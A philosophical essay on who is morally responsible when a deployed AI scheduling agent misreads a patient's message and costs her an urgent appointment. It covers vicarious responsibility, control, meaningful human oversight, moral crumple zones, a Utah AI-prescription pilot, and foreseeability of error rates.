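People sometimes call an artefact an agent because it has causal efficacy, meaning that it affects what happens, though always in combination with what people do. The scheduling agent is an agent in this sense, but so are many much simpler technologies.

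People may also mean that the artefact acts for someone, as in the surrogate model. Tollon's example is automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when it detects an object in front. The driver has in effect delegated this task, which is morally significant because it can save a pedestrian's life. Johnson and Noorman treat the comparison with human surrogates as a metaphor, which is more cautious than saying it reveals computers' moral agency. They point out that a writer who hires a literary agent delegates responsibility along with the task, whereas someone who uses an artefact delegates only the task. For example, we call a clock broken, not irresponsible, if its hands run backwards.

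The remaining conception is autonomy. Johnson and Noorman accept that artefacts can be autonomous in the engineer's sense, but they reserve the moral philosopher's sense for human beings because they think rules about how something ought to behave make no sense if it can't choose freely.

Tollon accepts causal efficacy and acting for another but objects to both senses of autonomy. He challenges the engineer's sense with an argument from Richard Alterman about how people develop intelligent systems. Developers first prepare a system and then run it, and only the running system is supposed to be autonomous. But when it hits an error, they return it to the first stage, repair it and run it again. The system's intelligence therefore comes from both stages and is largely a joint product of people and machine. Tollon infers that "autonomous" does not accurately describe systems at the level of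 their design, though it may still be useful for describing their behaviour.

This is a good reason not to give the machine sole credit for its abilities, but it does not show that the machine lacks independence while it runs. Employees also go back for training after mistakes, and they work unsupervised in between. The scheduling agent moved the patient's appointment without anyone's approval, however many times the vendor had repaired it.

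Tollon's objection to the moral sense is stronger. Johnson relies on a disputed view of free will, so anyone who wanted to know whether a machine could be a moral agent would first have to settle that dispute. Tollon prefers to keep autonomy and responsibility separate, and mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act free of coercion, but doesn't choose among them.

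Tollon supports the separation with an example. Someone programs a military drone with a target's location, and the drone carries out the strike by itself from take-off. The people there turn out to be civilians. Tollon says we would not hold the drone responsible, even though it was autonomous in the engineer's sense, because the harm was due to human error. Johnson and Noorman would agree. But the example is an easy one, as Tollon partly admits, because a person chose the location and got it wrong. In the clinic, by contrast, nobody chose the appointment that the agent moved.

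## What vicarious responsibility is, and whether a machine can give rise to it

If nobody at the clinic chose to move the patient's appointment, perhaps the manager is responsible for the move as employers are for what their staff do. Some writers define vicarious responsibility to include machines. *Moral Entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) applies the term whenever someone is responsible, in some sense, for the outcome of a process, which may be another person's action or an autonomous system's behaviour. This definition is very broad, since it also covers people's responsibility for how their own characters developed. A carpenter is responsible for what a saw does, but it would be odd to call that vicarious. We need to know whether the manager's relation to the scheduling agent is more like an employer's to a clerk or a carpenter's to a saw.

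### Related kinds of responsibility

In *Epistemic Complicity*, Boult (2024) describes Jim, who forgets to fasten the lid of his rubbish bin, so raccoons make a mess of his neighbour's yard. Jim is directly responsible for the mess. In another version, the bin is the job of Jim's ten-year-old son, who forgets. Jim's responsibility is then vicarious, and Boult thinks the neighbour can still fairly hold him accountable, though not in quite the same way or to the same degree.

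If Jim had instead seen his son leave the lid off and done nothing, he would be responsible for his own careless supervision, which is again direct responsibility. Some laws punish parents when a child commits a crime with the parents' gun, but Saylor Academy's *Vicarious Liability* explains that these laws punish the parents for letting the child get the gun. Encyclopedia.com's *Vicarious Liability* adds that people sometimes mislabel such laws as vicarious.

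At the clinic, ignoring a warning or failing to set an obvious limit would be the manager's own failure. We need the idea of vicarious responsibility only if he owes the patient something even though he chose, set up and supervised the agent well.

A gang leader who orders a robbery is complicit in it because he took part in someone else's crime. An employer can be liable for a driver's careless turn because of the employment relationship, even if the employer had nothing to do with the turn. Boult counts complicity as one form of vicarious responsibility, but he uses "responsible" to mean open to blame, and this section separates complicity from vicarious responsibility for clarity. The clinic's manager did not take part in anyone's wrongdoing, so that case is not one of complicity.

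The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that collective responsibility attaches causation and blame to a group rather than to separate individuals. If the clinic had several owners who voted to ignore complaints about the agent, we might blame them as a group. Jim's case involves no such group, since he and his son did not act together.

### Liability can pass, but guilt cannot

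Some philosophers deny that vicarious moral responsibility exists. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, thought it especially certain that nobody can be responsible "in the properly ethical sense, for the conduct of another".

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1968) took a more moderate position twenty years later in a paper with the same title. He begins with the ordinary case, in which a person is liable for a harm because of "contributory fault". This means that the person did the harmful thing or substantially contributed to it, the conduct was faulty, and the faulty part of it caused the harm. A driver with an expired licence who hits a pedestrian despite taking every care meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the expired licence did not cause the accident.

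On Feinberg's account, liability is vicarious when contributory fault, or some of its elements, belongs to one party but the liability falls on another. One of his examples is a company that insures an employer against the dishonesty of a new employee. If the employee embezzles money and disappears, the insurer must cover the loss even though the fault is entirely the employee's.

Only the liability passes to the company. Feinberg insists that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt", because guilt consists in deliberately breaking a prohibition. He thinks theologians found it easy to speak of vicarious guilt only because "guilt" had also meant the payment due for a sin, and one person can pay what another owes. Hannah Arendt agreed with him in a reply, *Collective Responsibility* (1987), and thought the distinction mattered politically. She observed that the cry "We are all guilty"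 in post-war Germany had helped to excuse the people who were actually guilty.

Some disagree. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) works towards an account of criminal liability based on relationships, though it recognises that the principle of fault is firmly established in criminal law. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, accepts that one person's blameworthiness can't rest directly on another's bad attitudes, but notes that many people would still call someone blameworthy for what another person did. These two ideas are compatible, since we can blame a gang leader for a robbery that others committed because of his own attitude to it.

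Feinberg's distinction fits our ordinary reactions well. The victim of the embezzlement can demand money from the insurer, but it would be strange to resent the insurer for the theft. Similarly, the clinic's patient might be entitled to amends from a careful manager but have no grounds to resent him.

The embezzler was guilty, however, whereas perhaps nobody in the clinic was. The scheduling agent contributed to the harm through a defect in how it processed the message, but a software defect is not a culpable act. If vicarious liability requires someone else to be at fault, the manager can't be vicariously liable. Feinberg's phrase about "elements" of fault may also cover a party that only causes the harm.

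### Defining vicarious responsibility and justifying it

Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility*, separate two problems. The explication problem is how to define vicarious responsibility, since responsibility usually involves taking part in something and "vicarious" seems to rule that out. The justification problem is how it can be fair to hold a party that may be entirely faultless responsible for another's misdeeds. Later papers, including Boult's and Miloš Kosterec's *Mind the Vicarious Responsibility* (2024), cite their work.

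They solve the explication problem by distinguishing contributing to a harm from having to bear the consequences. A small child or an animal can break an expensive vase in a hotel, but neither owes the hotel anything. On their definition, a person is vicariously responsible for an outcome if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome belongs to some class of prohibited outcomes.
2. Another entity causally contributed to it.
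3. The person is voluntarily involved in a relationship with that entity.
4. That class of outcomes falls within the scope of the relationship.

In one example, a man called Andrew has a cat, Bailey, that bites his neighbour Colin. Andrew is vicariously responsible for the bite because he chose to keep a cat, and the relationship between pets and owners covers harm to other people. Other relationships cover only some of what a person does. A university is not responsible if one of its researchers breaks a pub window in his free time, but it may be if he carelessly leaks his students' data.

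A person can be vicariously responsible whether or not they are at fault themselves. An employer who gives a worker a faulty tool may be responsible both for supplying the tool and, vicariously, for the worker's carelessness in using it. The clinic's manager could likewise be responsible in both ways.

Glavaničová and Pascucci reject several common answers to the justification problem. Employers' greater ability to pay can't justify their liability, because an employer may be bankrupt while the employee is rich, and plenty of uninvolved people are richer than either. Employers' control over their staff can't justify it, because an airline can't direct every decision its pilots make but may still be liable. The threat of liability may encourage employers to take care, but it doesn't explain why an employer who took care still has to pay. Authorisation can't be the general answer, because parents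 often repair damage they never authorised their children to do.

Their answer is that the responsible person made a voluntary choice. Someone who lends a car chooses to be involved with the driver, so it may be fair to hold the lender responsible for the driver's carelessness, but not if the driver took the car without permission. They support this with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. Moral reaction responsibility makes someone open to praise or criticism for an action. Substantive responsibility concerns what people owe one another, which depends on the choices they have made and the opportunities they had to choose. A vicariously responsible person has substantive responsibility but need not deserve criticism. In the terms used here, the person would have to make amends and so be answerable, without being blameworthy.

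The clinic case seems to fit. The manager chose to use the agent, and the agent contributed to an urgent patient losing her urgent appointment, which any clinic should prevent. He would therefore owe the patient something even if he had been careful. The receptionist probably would not, if the manager installed the agent without asking. Glavaničová and Pascucci think that the choice to enter such a relationship justifies the responsibility, and that benefits like the manager's only explain why people enter it.

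Choice alone can't be enough, though. People choose their friends, but they aren't answerable for a friend's burglaries. Glavaničová and Pascucci would say that burglaries fall outside the scope of friendship. But they also say that a relationship implicitly specifies the outcomes for which a party is answerable, so their definition risks being circular. They make the same criticism of judges who defend vicarious liability simply by calling it fair.

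For employees, contracts and court decisions do much to settle the scope. Moral roles are often less precise, as Glavaničová and Pascucci admit, and people have had little time to develop shared expectations about scheduling agents. Their account plausibly explains why the manager might have to make amends, but not how much he should have to do.

A companion paper, *Vicarious liability*, applies the idea to harms from design defects in AI. It proposes two versions of vicarious liability for manufacturers. One would fit easily into existing law, while the other would cover more cases but require changing the law. The clinic's vendor, rather than the manager, would therefore be responsible. The paper is mainly about legal consequences, though it suggests that vicarious liability also offers insights into moral responsibility.

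### A tool or an agent

The definition's second condition requires only that some entity causally contributed to the harm. If any object counts as an entity, a homeowner is vicariously responsible when a loose roof tile hits a passer-by, though most of us would simply say that the homeowner is responsible for the roof. Glavaničová and Pascucci explicitly include animals and corporations, but they don't say what a thing must be like to count as an entity.

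This leads to a dilemma for anyone who calls the manager vicariously responsible. If the scheduling agent is only a tool, his responsibility is direct, because he used it and had no other party's conduct to answer for. If the agent is a full moral agent, it should answer for its own conduct.

The second half of the dilemma is weak. Clerks and drivers are full moral agents, and their employers can be responsible for what they do. Peter Cane, the legal theorist whose work Glavaničová and Pascucci draw on, describes vicarious liability as something the two parties share. If the scheduling agent could answer for itself, the patient could complain to both the agent and the manager.

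Boult defends the distinction between direct and vicarious responsibility with an argument from Gardner. If a woman promises to visit her uncle, her friends can remind her or drive her there, but only she can keep the promise. So a friend who is partly to blame if she breaks it must be responsible in a different way than she is. The argument works only if the party someone else is vicariously responsible for has reasons of their own to live up to. Jim's son had such a reason, because the bin was his job. A saw has none. The scheduling agent probably has none either, because its tasks are not duties.

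### Children, animals and software

A possible reply is that some things are neither tools nor full agents. Nobody seriously blames a toddler who breaks a vase, but we expect the parents to offer to pay, even if they were watching as closely as anyone could. The toddler did not break a promise or neglect a duty. The parents' responsibility seems to depend on the fact that the toddler moved around and picked things up without their deciding each movement. Unlike a roof tile, a dog and the scheduling agent also act in this way.

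On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), the philosopher John Danaher defends comparing robots with animals. He notes that people usually compare them with pets and domesticated animals, and mentions the sheepdog, which can be both a family pet and a farm worker. Like a sheepdog, the scheduling agent works for someone, behaves in ways shaped by training, and doesn't wait for approval before each move. If a sheepdog drove its flock into the road and a cyclist crashed, blaming the dog would not be enough to excuse the farmer.

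Philosophers disagree about whether an owner's responsibility for an animal is vicarious. Glavaničová and Pascucci say that Andrew's responsibility for his cat is, and Garcia-Godinez says the same of a dog's owner, who owns the consequences of the dog's behaviour without being its author. Feinberg instead groups keeping wild animals with lighting fires and using high explosives. These activities are very dangerous, and people are warned in advance that the law will make them compensate anyone they hurt, however careful they are. On this view, a tiger's owner is responsible for keeping a dangerous animal, much as someone who uses dynamite is responsible for using it, rather than for the tiger's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's.

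The two classifications give the same result for a tiger but could differ for a scheduling agent, because booking appointments is not obviously a very dangerous activity. If it isn't, a careful manager would escape responsibility under Feinberg's category but not under one based on his relationship to the agent.

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Johnson and Verdicchio argue that comparing humanoid robots to animals misleads us about robots' moral status, about legal liability, and about how our treatment of robots affects our treatment of one another. According to a University of Bergen summary, they accept that people can train and become attached to both animals and robots, and that both can help or harm us. But animals, unlike robots, are living things that feel and suffer.

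This is a good objection to the argument that we should be kind to robots because we should be kind to dogs. It has less force when the question is who must answer for a harm. Whether the cat can suffer makes no difference to Andrew's responsibility for Colin's bite. If someone replaced Bailey with a mechanical cat that behaved in the same way, Colin would still hold Andrew responsible.

Johnson's earlier work suggests a better objection. No one designs a cat's tendency to bite, but people do design robots and software to respond in certain ways. Colin might therefore have a complaint against the maker of the mechanical cat, which he couldn't have with the real one. This is a reason not to apply the rules for pet owners to machines unchanged, since they may assign too much responsibility to the owner and too little to the maker. But it doesn't show that the owner has no vicarious responsibility.

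Some software can therefore plausibly give rise to vicarious responsibility, if the term does not require wrongdoing by another party. If it does, we should say instead that the manager has strict responsibility for using the agent. The patient would probably not care which description we chose, as long as the manager owed her the same amends.

### Which side Johnson is on

Johnson's account in *Computer systems* supports direct responsibility, because if the software is part of what the manager does, nobody else's conduct is involved. Her work with Powers compares computer systems to surrogate agents such as stockbrokers. This comes closer to the vicarious view, because a stockbroker is a separate party from the client, but she later treated that comparison as only a metaphor.

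The vicarious reading comes largely from later authors. Goetze lists Johnson's 2015 paper *Technology With No Human Responsibility?* among analyses of vicarious responsibility. Goetze's definition is broad enough to include the paper, but it would also include an account of a carpenter's responsibility for what a saw does.

Johnson's view resembles the master's tort theory, a legal theory that attributes the employee's action itself to the employer. If the theory is right, "vicarious" is a misnomer, because the employer is liable for their own act. Glavaničová and Pascucci reject it, partly because it treats employers as having done things they didn't do, and partly because holding only the employer responsible lets the employee escape responsibility. These are good objections in the case of employees, but they are much weaker against Johnson. If software is not an agent, only the people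 involved could have performed the action, and holding them alone responsible doesn't excuse a guilty employee.

The manager's defence depends on which reading we adopt. On Johnson's reading, he moved the appointment himself without knowing it, and people who do harm unknowingly can often escape blame by showing that they took care and could not have known better. On the vicarious reading, his care would protect him from blame but not from having to make amends, just as a careful employer may still have to pay for a driver's mistake. The vicarious reading is therefore better for a patient who wants compensation from a careful manager. To blame him, she must show that he did something wrong himself, which depends on what he could control and could have known.

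## Control: how much a deployer needs to have

The clinic's manager decided whether the scheduling agent ran, what it could change in the diary and who would check its work. He did not control its individual actions, one of which caused the patient to lose her sight. Whether that lack of control excuses him depends on the control condition, the principle that people are responsible only for what was in some sense under their control. Philosophers disagree about what kind of control the principle requires.

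### Intending, guiding and preventing

On the simplest reading, people control an outcome only if they intend it, but requiring intention for responsibility would excuse almost everyone who is merely careless. The manager would not be responsible for the injury, because he did not intend it. Neither would a manager who had received three complaints about misread messages and thrown them away. Most drunk drivers would also be excused, since they seldom mean to hit anyone.

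The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a less demanding reading in a 1998 book. People have "guidance control" over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons, such as their ordinary deliberation. Responding to reasons requires only that the person recognise reasons in a pattern others can understand, and that at least some good reason to act differently would have moved them. They add that a person is responsible for a consequence only if the events leading from the action to the consequence are also sensitive to what the person does.

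The manager had guidance control over deploying the agent. If the vendor had told him that it lost one urgent appointment in fifty, he would presumably have kept it away from urgent patients, and this patient would have kept her slot. But this test may be too easy to meet. The organiser of a cricket match also meets it, because organisers act for reasons and nobody would be hit by the ball if there were no match. Guidance control distinguishes people who decide for themselves from people under hypnosis or compulsion, but not careful deployers from careless ones.

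On a third reading, control requires that the person could have prevented the outcome. Fischer and Ravizza reject this as a general requirement. They imagine a learner who steers a car to the right while an instructor with a second set of controls is ready to turn it right if the learner tries anything else. The learner can't prevent the car from going right, but she is still responsible for steering it that way.

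Nobody was waiting to misplace the appointment if the agent didn't, so this objection does not affect the clinic. But "could have prevented" is ambiguous. People who don't know a safe's combination can open it in the sense that some sequence of turns would work, but they can't open it in any useful sense. Before that Monday, the manager could have prevented the harm in the useful sense, by limiting what the agent could do with urgent appointments. On the Monday, he could have prevented it only in the first sense, because he didn't know there was anything to stop.

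### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Tracing is the usual way to hold people responsible for something they no longer control. It bases their responsibility on an earlier choice that they did control. A very drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home.

Porter's argument about delegation is a form of tracing. She accepts that some deployers lack control while the system runs, but she treats delegation as an exception to the control condition. This goes further than the example of the drunk driver, because deploying a system is often sensible, while the driver's earlier choice was plainly wrong.

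In one of Porter's cases, David manages an excellent care home and introduces robots that help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and the robots adjust their pressure and speed to each person. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter thinks that David and the developers were arguably not negligent in failing to foresee this.

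We can trace Tom's injury to David's decision to use the robots, but there is little to blame in that decision. It spared the staff heavy work and helped the residents, who were also the people at risk. Tracing justifies blame for a later harm only if the earlier choice was itself blameworthy. Similarly, a driver with no history of illness who has a first seizure at the wheel is not to blame for the crash, because the decision to drive was reasonable.

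Tracing may still identify someone who is answerable. Tom can properly ask David why a robot was lifting him, because David authorised the robot to do work that David's staff would otherwise have done. This authorisation also stops the tracing from going back indefinitely. Tom would not have been hurt if David had become a baker, but David did not delegate anything to a robot by choosing his career.

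The result of tracing for the clinic's manager depends heavily on details that the case leaves open. If the vendor offered a setting that sent changes to urgent appointments to the receptionist, and the manager left it off to save time, tracing leads back to ordinary carelessness. If he had tested the agent on several hundred old messages, including urgent ones, and it had handled them well, tracing would lead back to a choice much like David's. Most philosophers who use tracing also require that the later harm was foreseeable when the earlier choice was made, so control alone does not settle whether he was to blame.

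### Meaningful human control

Tracing works backwards from a harm, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how people can design systems so that responsibility can be traced. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many states and scholars agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but they lacked a detailed theory of what it was. Some thought careful planning before an attack could provide it, while others insisted that a person must decide shortly before each attack. The clinic had a similar choice between careful settings and a receptionist who approved every move.

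Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
2. **Tracing.** The system's design makes it possible always to trace the outcome of its operations back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

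Neither condition requires a person to approve each act, so a system could run for months without human intervention and still meet both. A person can also be "in the loop" without meaningful control, for instance if their whole task is to press a button whenever a light goes on. Or a person may affect the outcome without being in a position to understand what the system can do.

A single misreading does not show that the scheduling agent failed the tracking condition. Good clerks misread messages too, and Fischer and Ravizza never required a mechanism to respond to every reason. The nineteen-day wait is stronger evidence of failure, because the agent apparently gave no weight to the urgency of the patient's condition. The clinic could switch the agent off but did not have meaningful control over how it treated urgent patients.

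It matters whose reasons the system has to track. The agent may have served the manager's wishes faithfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to moral reasons, which helps, but they mean the designers' and deployers' moral reasons. If a deployer gives too little thought to patients, a system that tracks his reasons will also give them too little weight. The condition works better if it includes the reasons he ought to have had.

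Another problem with making meaningful control a requirement for responsibility is that a manager who deployed a badly controlled agent could use that lack of control as an excuse. The excuse would be stronger the less control he had. We can avoid this by saying that deployers have a duty to secure meaningful control before they switch a system on, since the manager did control whether he met that duty. This fits with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who present their conditions for meaningful control as design requirements.

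### Giving up the control condition

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, doubt that anyone can fully control a machine that learns. Such a machine needs background assumptions to learn from experience. The scheduling agent, for example, works well only if new messages resemble those it learned from. These assumptions are conjectures. Testing may support them, but it can't guarantee that next month's patients will write like last month's. This limits how well anyone can predict or control what the machine will do.

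Andreas Matthias argued that this loss of control leaves a responsibility gap. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini deny that every kind of responsibility requires control. Society can decide who should answer for the damage that learning robots do, even if nobody could have controlled the particular act. Marino and Tamburrini's *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006) had already discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together, as matters for a policy on ascribing responsibility.

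One objection is that this replaces moral responsibility with legal responsibility. A law that requires the clinic to pay can't make the manager deserve resentment. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls a legal framework of liability a "workaround" because it leaves the moral question unanswered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. This worry is most serious for criminal punishment, since some rules of compensation require only a fairly simple causal connection.

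The reply succeeds for blame. It is less convincing if it assumes that every moral responsibility requires control. If Andrew's cat bites his neighbour, Andrew may owe the neighbour an apology and the doctor's bill, even if no law requires it and he couldn't have stopped the cat. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini could therefore drop the control condition for answerability and keep it for blameworthiness. Because a policy alone does not provide a moral reason for making a particular person answer, they would then need to supply one, such as the manager's choice to use the agent.

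Their argument about learning also leaves people with more control than it may suggest. A program that sorts messages into cancellations and everything else can mistake other messages for cancellations or miss real ones, and its developer can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. The clinic might have had an agent that almost never mistook a worried patient's message for a cancellation but often asked patients to confirm what they had already made clear. Although nobody could have chosen which individual messages the agent would misread, somebody chose the balance between the two kinds of mistake or accepted it without looking.

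### Supervisors with a button and little else

The receptionist could see the move and switch off the agent, so on paper the receptionist had more control that Monday than anyone else. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why this can mislead. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

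One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, surrounded by alarms, concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

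Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had control over the pumps, but they lacked the information to use it well. Other supervisors lack time. In another of Porter's cases, a self-driving car detects a child late and prompts its passenger to take over, but she has too few seconds to respond. The car's design documents give her an opportunity to prevent the accident, but in practice she has none.

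However, a badly designed job does not excuse everything its holder does. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. US investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Both findings can be correct. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The concept of a moral crumple zone is a good reason to look beyond the nearest person, but we still have to ask what that person could reasonably have done.

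The receptionist would have needed to compare each move with the message behind it. At half a minute each, sixty moves would take half an hour. If the manager set aside that half hour and the receptionist spent it chatting, the receptionist deserves some blame. If the manager expected the receptionist to check the moves between phone calls, the screen reassured him but provided little actual supervision.

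*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) argues that at least one person must have both decisive control over a system's outcomes and an informed understanding of them. Probably nobody at the clinic had both. The manager could change the settings but knew little about how the agent read messages, while the vendor knew more but didn't run the clinic. The standard is sensible for setting up a system, but it would be a poor test of who is responsible afterwards, because the manager could have asked the vendor and should not benefit from failing to ask.

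### The Utah prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces human control in planned steps. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that its AI would issue initial prescriptions for acne after a patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

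Other reports give different details. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the second, a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the last, the review covers a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation of care. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the second-stage reviews are daily.

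During the first stage the physicians can prevent any particular prescription, so the AI is in effect making recommendations. They have real control as long as they examine each case properly. The company reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, and it is hard to stay alert for disagreements that rare. Having two physicians work independently should help.

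In the second stage the physicians can no longer prevent a bad prescription, but they can limit its effects by telling the patient to stop. Their control depends on how soon they review the prescription and how quickly the harm develops. For a cream that irritates the skin, a review within a week may be soon enough. A review that late would not have helped the clinic's patient, who wrote on a Monday about a Thursday appointment, but a daily review could have saved her sight.

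By the third stage, the physicians mostly control the system's general behaviour. If they check a random tenth of prescriptions, a single mistake has a 10% chance of being in the sample, while a fault that affects 22 patients has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated mistakes, but it does little to protect the first patient affected. If that patient's prescription was never in the sample, blaming the physician for missing the mistake would be unfair and would make the physician a moral crumple zone.

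Other people keep control throughout. The AI can choose only from treatments people have approved in advance, and it can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. These limits stay the same however many patients it treats. According to ABC News, the company can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The last requirement is weaker than it sounds, because 100 patients could pass without a serious event even if the true rate were almost 3%.

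The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and bars its terms of service from disclaiming legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. A contract can't make the company blameworthy for a mistake it had no fair chance to prevent. But here the company's assigned responsibility roughly matches its control, since it runs the system and can stop it at any stage. The state also has some control, because it decides whether the physicians may reduce their role.

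The clinic's manager gave his agent more freedom on its first day than Nolla Health's AI will have in its last stage, when physicians will still review a sample and every side effect. He could have had the receptionist approve all changes to urgent appointments for the first month, then checked how often the receptionist disagreed with the agent. That was within his control on every reading of control except the one that requires him to intend the harm. A month of checking might have revealed that the agent had trouble with sentences like the patient's, but it might not have if no patient wrote one that month.

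## Foreseeability: what a deployer must be able to know

The foreseeability condition covers what people should have known as well as what they did know. Whether the clinic's manager meets it depends on how precisely he had to foresee the outcome. He could have known that his scheduling agent would sooner or later misread a message from someone who needed to see a doctor quickly, but not that it would mistake a worried patient's message for a cancellation on a particular Monday.

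### Kinds and instances of harm

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a disagreement about how specifically a person must be able to foresee a consequence to be responsible for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the person must have been able to foresee the specific consequence, while John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini are among those who think it is enough to foresee a consequence of that kind. For example, a teacher might know she ought to prepare for class, fail to do so, and then give a wrong answer to an important question. She couldn't have predicted the question, but she could foresee that she might mislead her students, and most of us would blame her for it. If she had to be able to foresee the exact mistake, she would have an excuse, and so would almost everyone who deploys an autonomous system, because such systems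 select actions that nobody specified in advance.

We can describe a kind of harm as broadly as we like, and anyone who installs software can foresee "something bad". A workable limit is to count only descriptions that would have given the manager a reason to take a particular precaution. "The agent may give away an urgent patient's slot" is a reason to have someone check changes to urgent appointments, while "software makes mistakes" gives him very little to act on. The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct risky. If the patient had crashed her car while reading the agent's message, the manager's failure to guard against misreadings would not make him responsible for the crash.

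Some philosophers would drop the foreseeability requirement altogether. The encyclopedia's objection is the case of a pilot who skips her checklist and crashes, after which the airline goes bankrupt. She had good reason to think its finances were sound, and it seems wrong to hold her responsible for the bankruptcy. Vargas's example of Jeff, however, supports dropping the requirement. As a teenager, Jeff deliberately makes himself into a jerk, and years later he callously lays off his employees. Vargas thinks we blame Jeff for this even though he could not have foreseen it at school. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point, which is about as much as the clinic's manager could foresee.

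### The clinic in numbers

Suppose the agent makes 50,000 changes a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a patient. The expected number of harms is five a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any harm is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 99.3%. The manager can be nearly certain that the agent will harm a patient during the year, but he can't predict which changes will do so.

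Errors by one program are probably not independent, since an agent that misreads one sentence containing "if" may well misread the next. The harms therefore cluster, though their average stays the same. If fifteen came together in one year out of three, the manager would still expect an average of five a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year would fall to one in three. It would be harder for him to predict a bad year, but easier to spot the fault once one began.

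Suppose that staff review the riskiest 2% of changes before they take effect, and that this prevents four of the five harms. Reviewing these 1,000 changes at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. This works out to about 21 hours for each patient spared. The review is this effective only because the risk is concentrated in the reviewed changes, which would have caused four harms in 1,000. If staff reviewed a random 2% instead, they could expect to prevent one harm in ten years.

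A manager who knows these figures and skips the review is blameworthy. He has let four people a year come to harm to save two weeks' work, and not knowing who they would be doesn't excuse him. The patient who lost her sight has a particularly strong complaint, because the review would have covered the kind of change that harmed her. Someone harmed by a routine change that nobody would have reviewed can't blame the injury on the missing review, though the manager still has to explain why he used the agent at all.

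With the review in place, the manager should still expect one harm a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Checking the other 49,000 changes would take more than 4,000 hours a year, which is over two full-time jobs. That is a lot for a small clinic, though perhaps not absurd when the harm is blindness, and he can't decide by arithmetic alone. If, without the agent, a receptionist booking by hand would harm three patients a year, he has made his patients safer and has a good defence against blame. He would still owe the injured patient an explanation, probably some amends, and a serious look at whether the review should cover cases like hers. And since he expected such a case, he should have decided beforehand how a patient with worsening symptoms could reach a doctor without going through the agent.

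Johnson remarks that people who launch an unpredictable system are engaging in risky behaviour, and this is true of the manager in both versions. How much he is to blame depends on how much of the risk he could have removed, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

### Finding out the error rate

Few managers will know a rate of harmful mistakes like 1 in 10,000, and the clinic's manager could hardly discover it by himself. If he tried the agent on 500 old messages, he would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful mistakes. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, he would need about 30,000 changes in a row without a harmful mistake, which would take seven months of normal use. A vendor with a hundred such clinics could see 500 harmful mistakes in a year, provided the clinics reported them, so the manager's best option is to ask the vendor. Even then, the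 vendor's average may not fit his clinic, because the agent adapts to the patients it deals with.

Even a published figure may not be the one a deployer needs. The reported agreement rate for Utah's acne prescriptions is more than 96%, so a physician can expect up to four disagreements in a hundred cases. But the physician can't work out from that rate how many of the disputed prescriptions would have hurt anyone.

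### The manager who never asked

Suppose the manager never asked the vendor about errors, and so did not know that a review was worth having. According to Robichaud's (2025) review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that people are to blame only if the blame goes back to a wrong they committed knowingly. He would therefore excuse the manager in most versions of this story.

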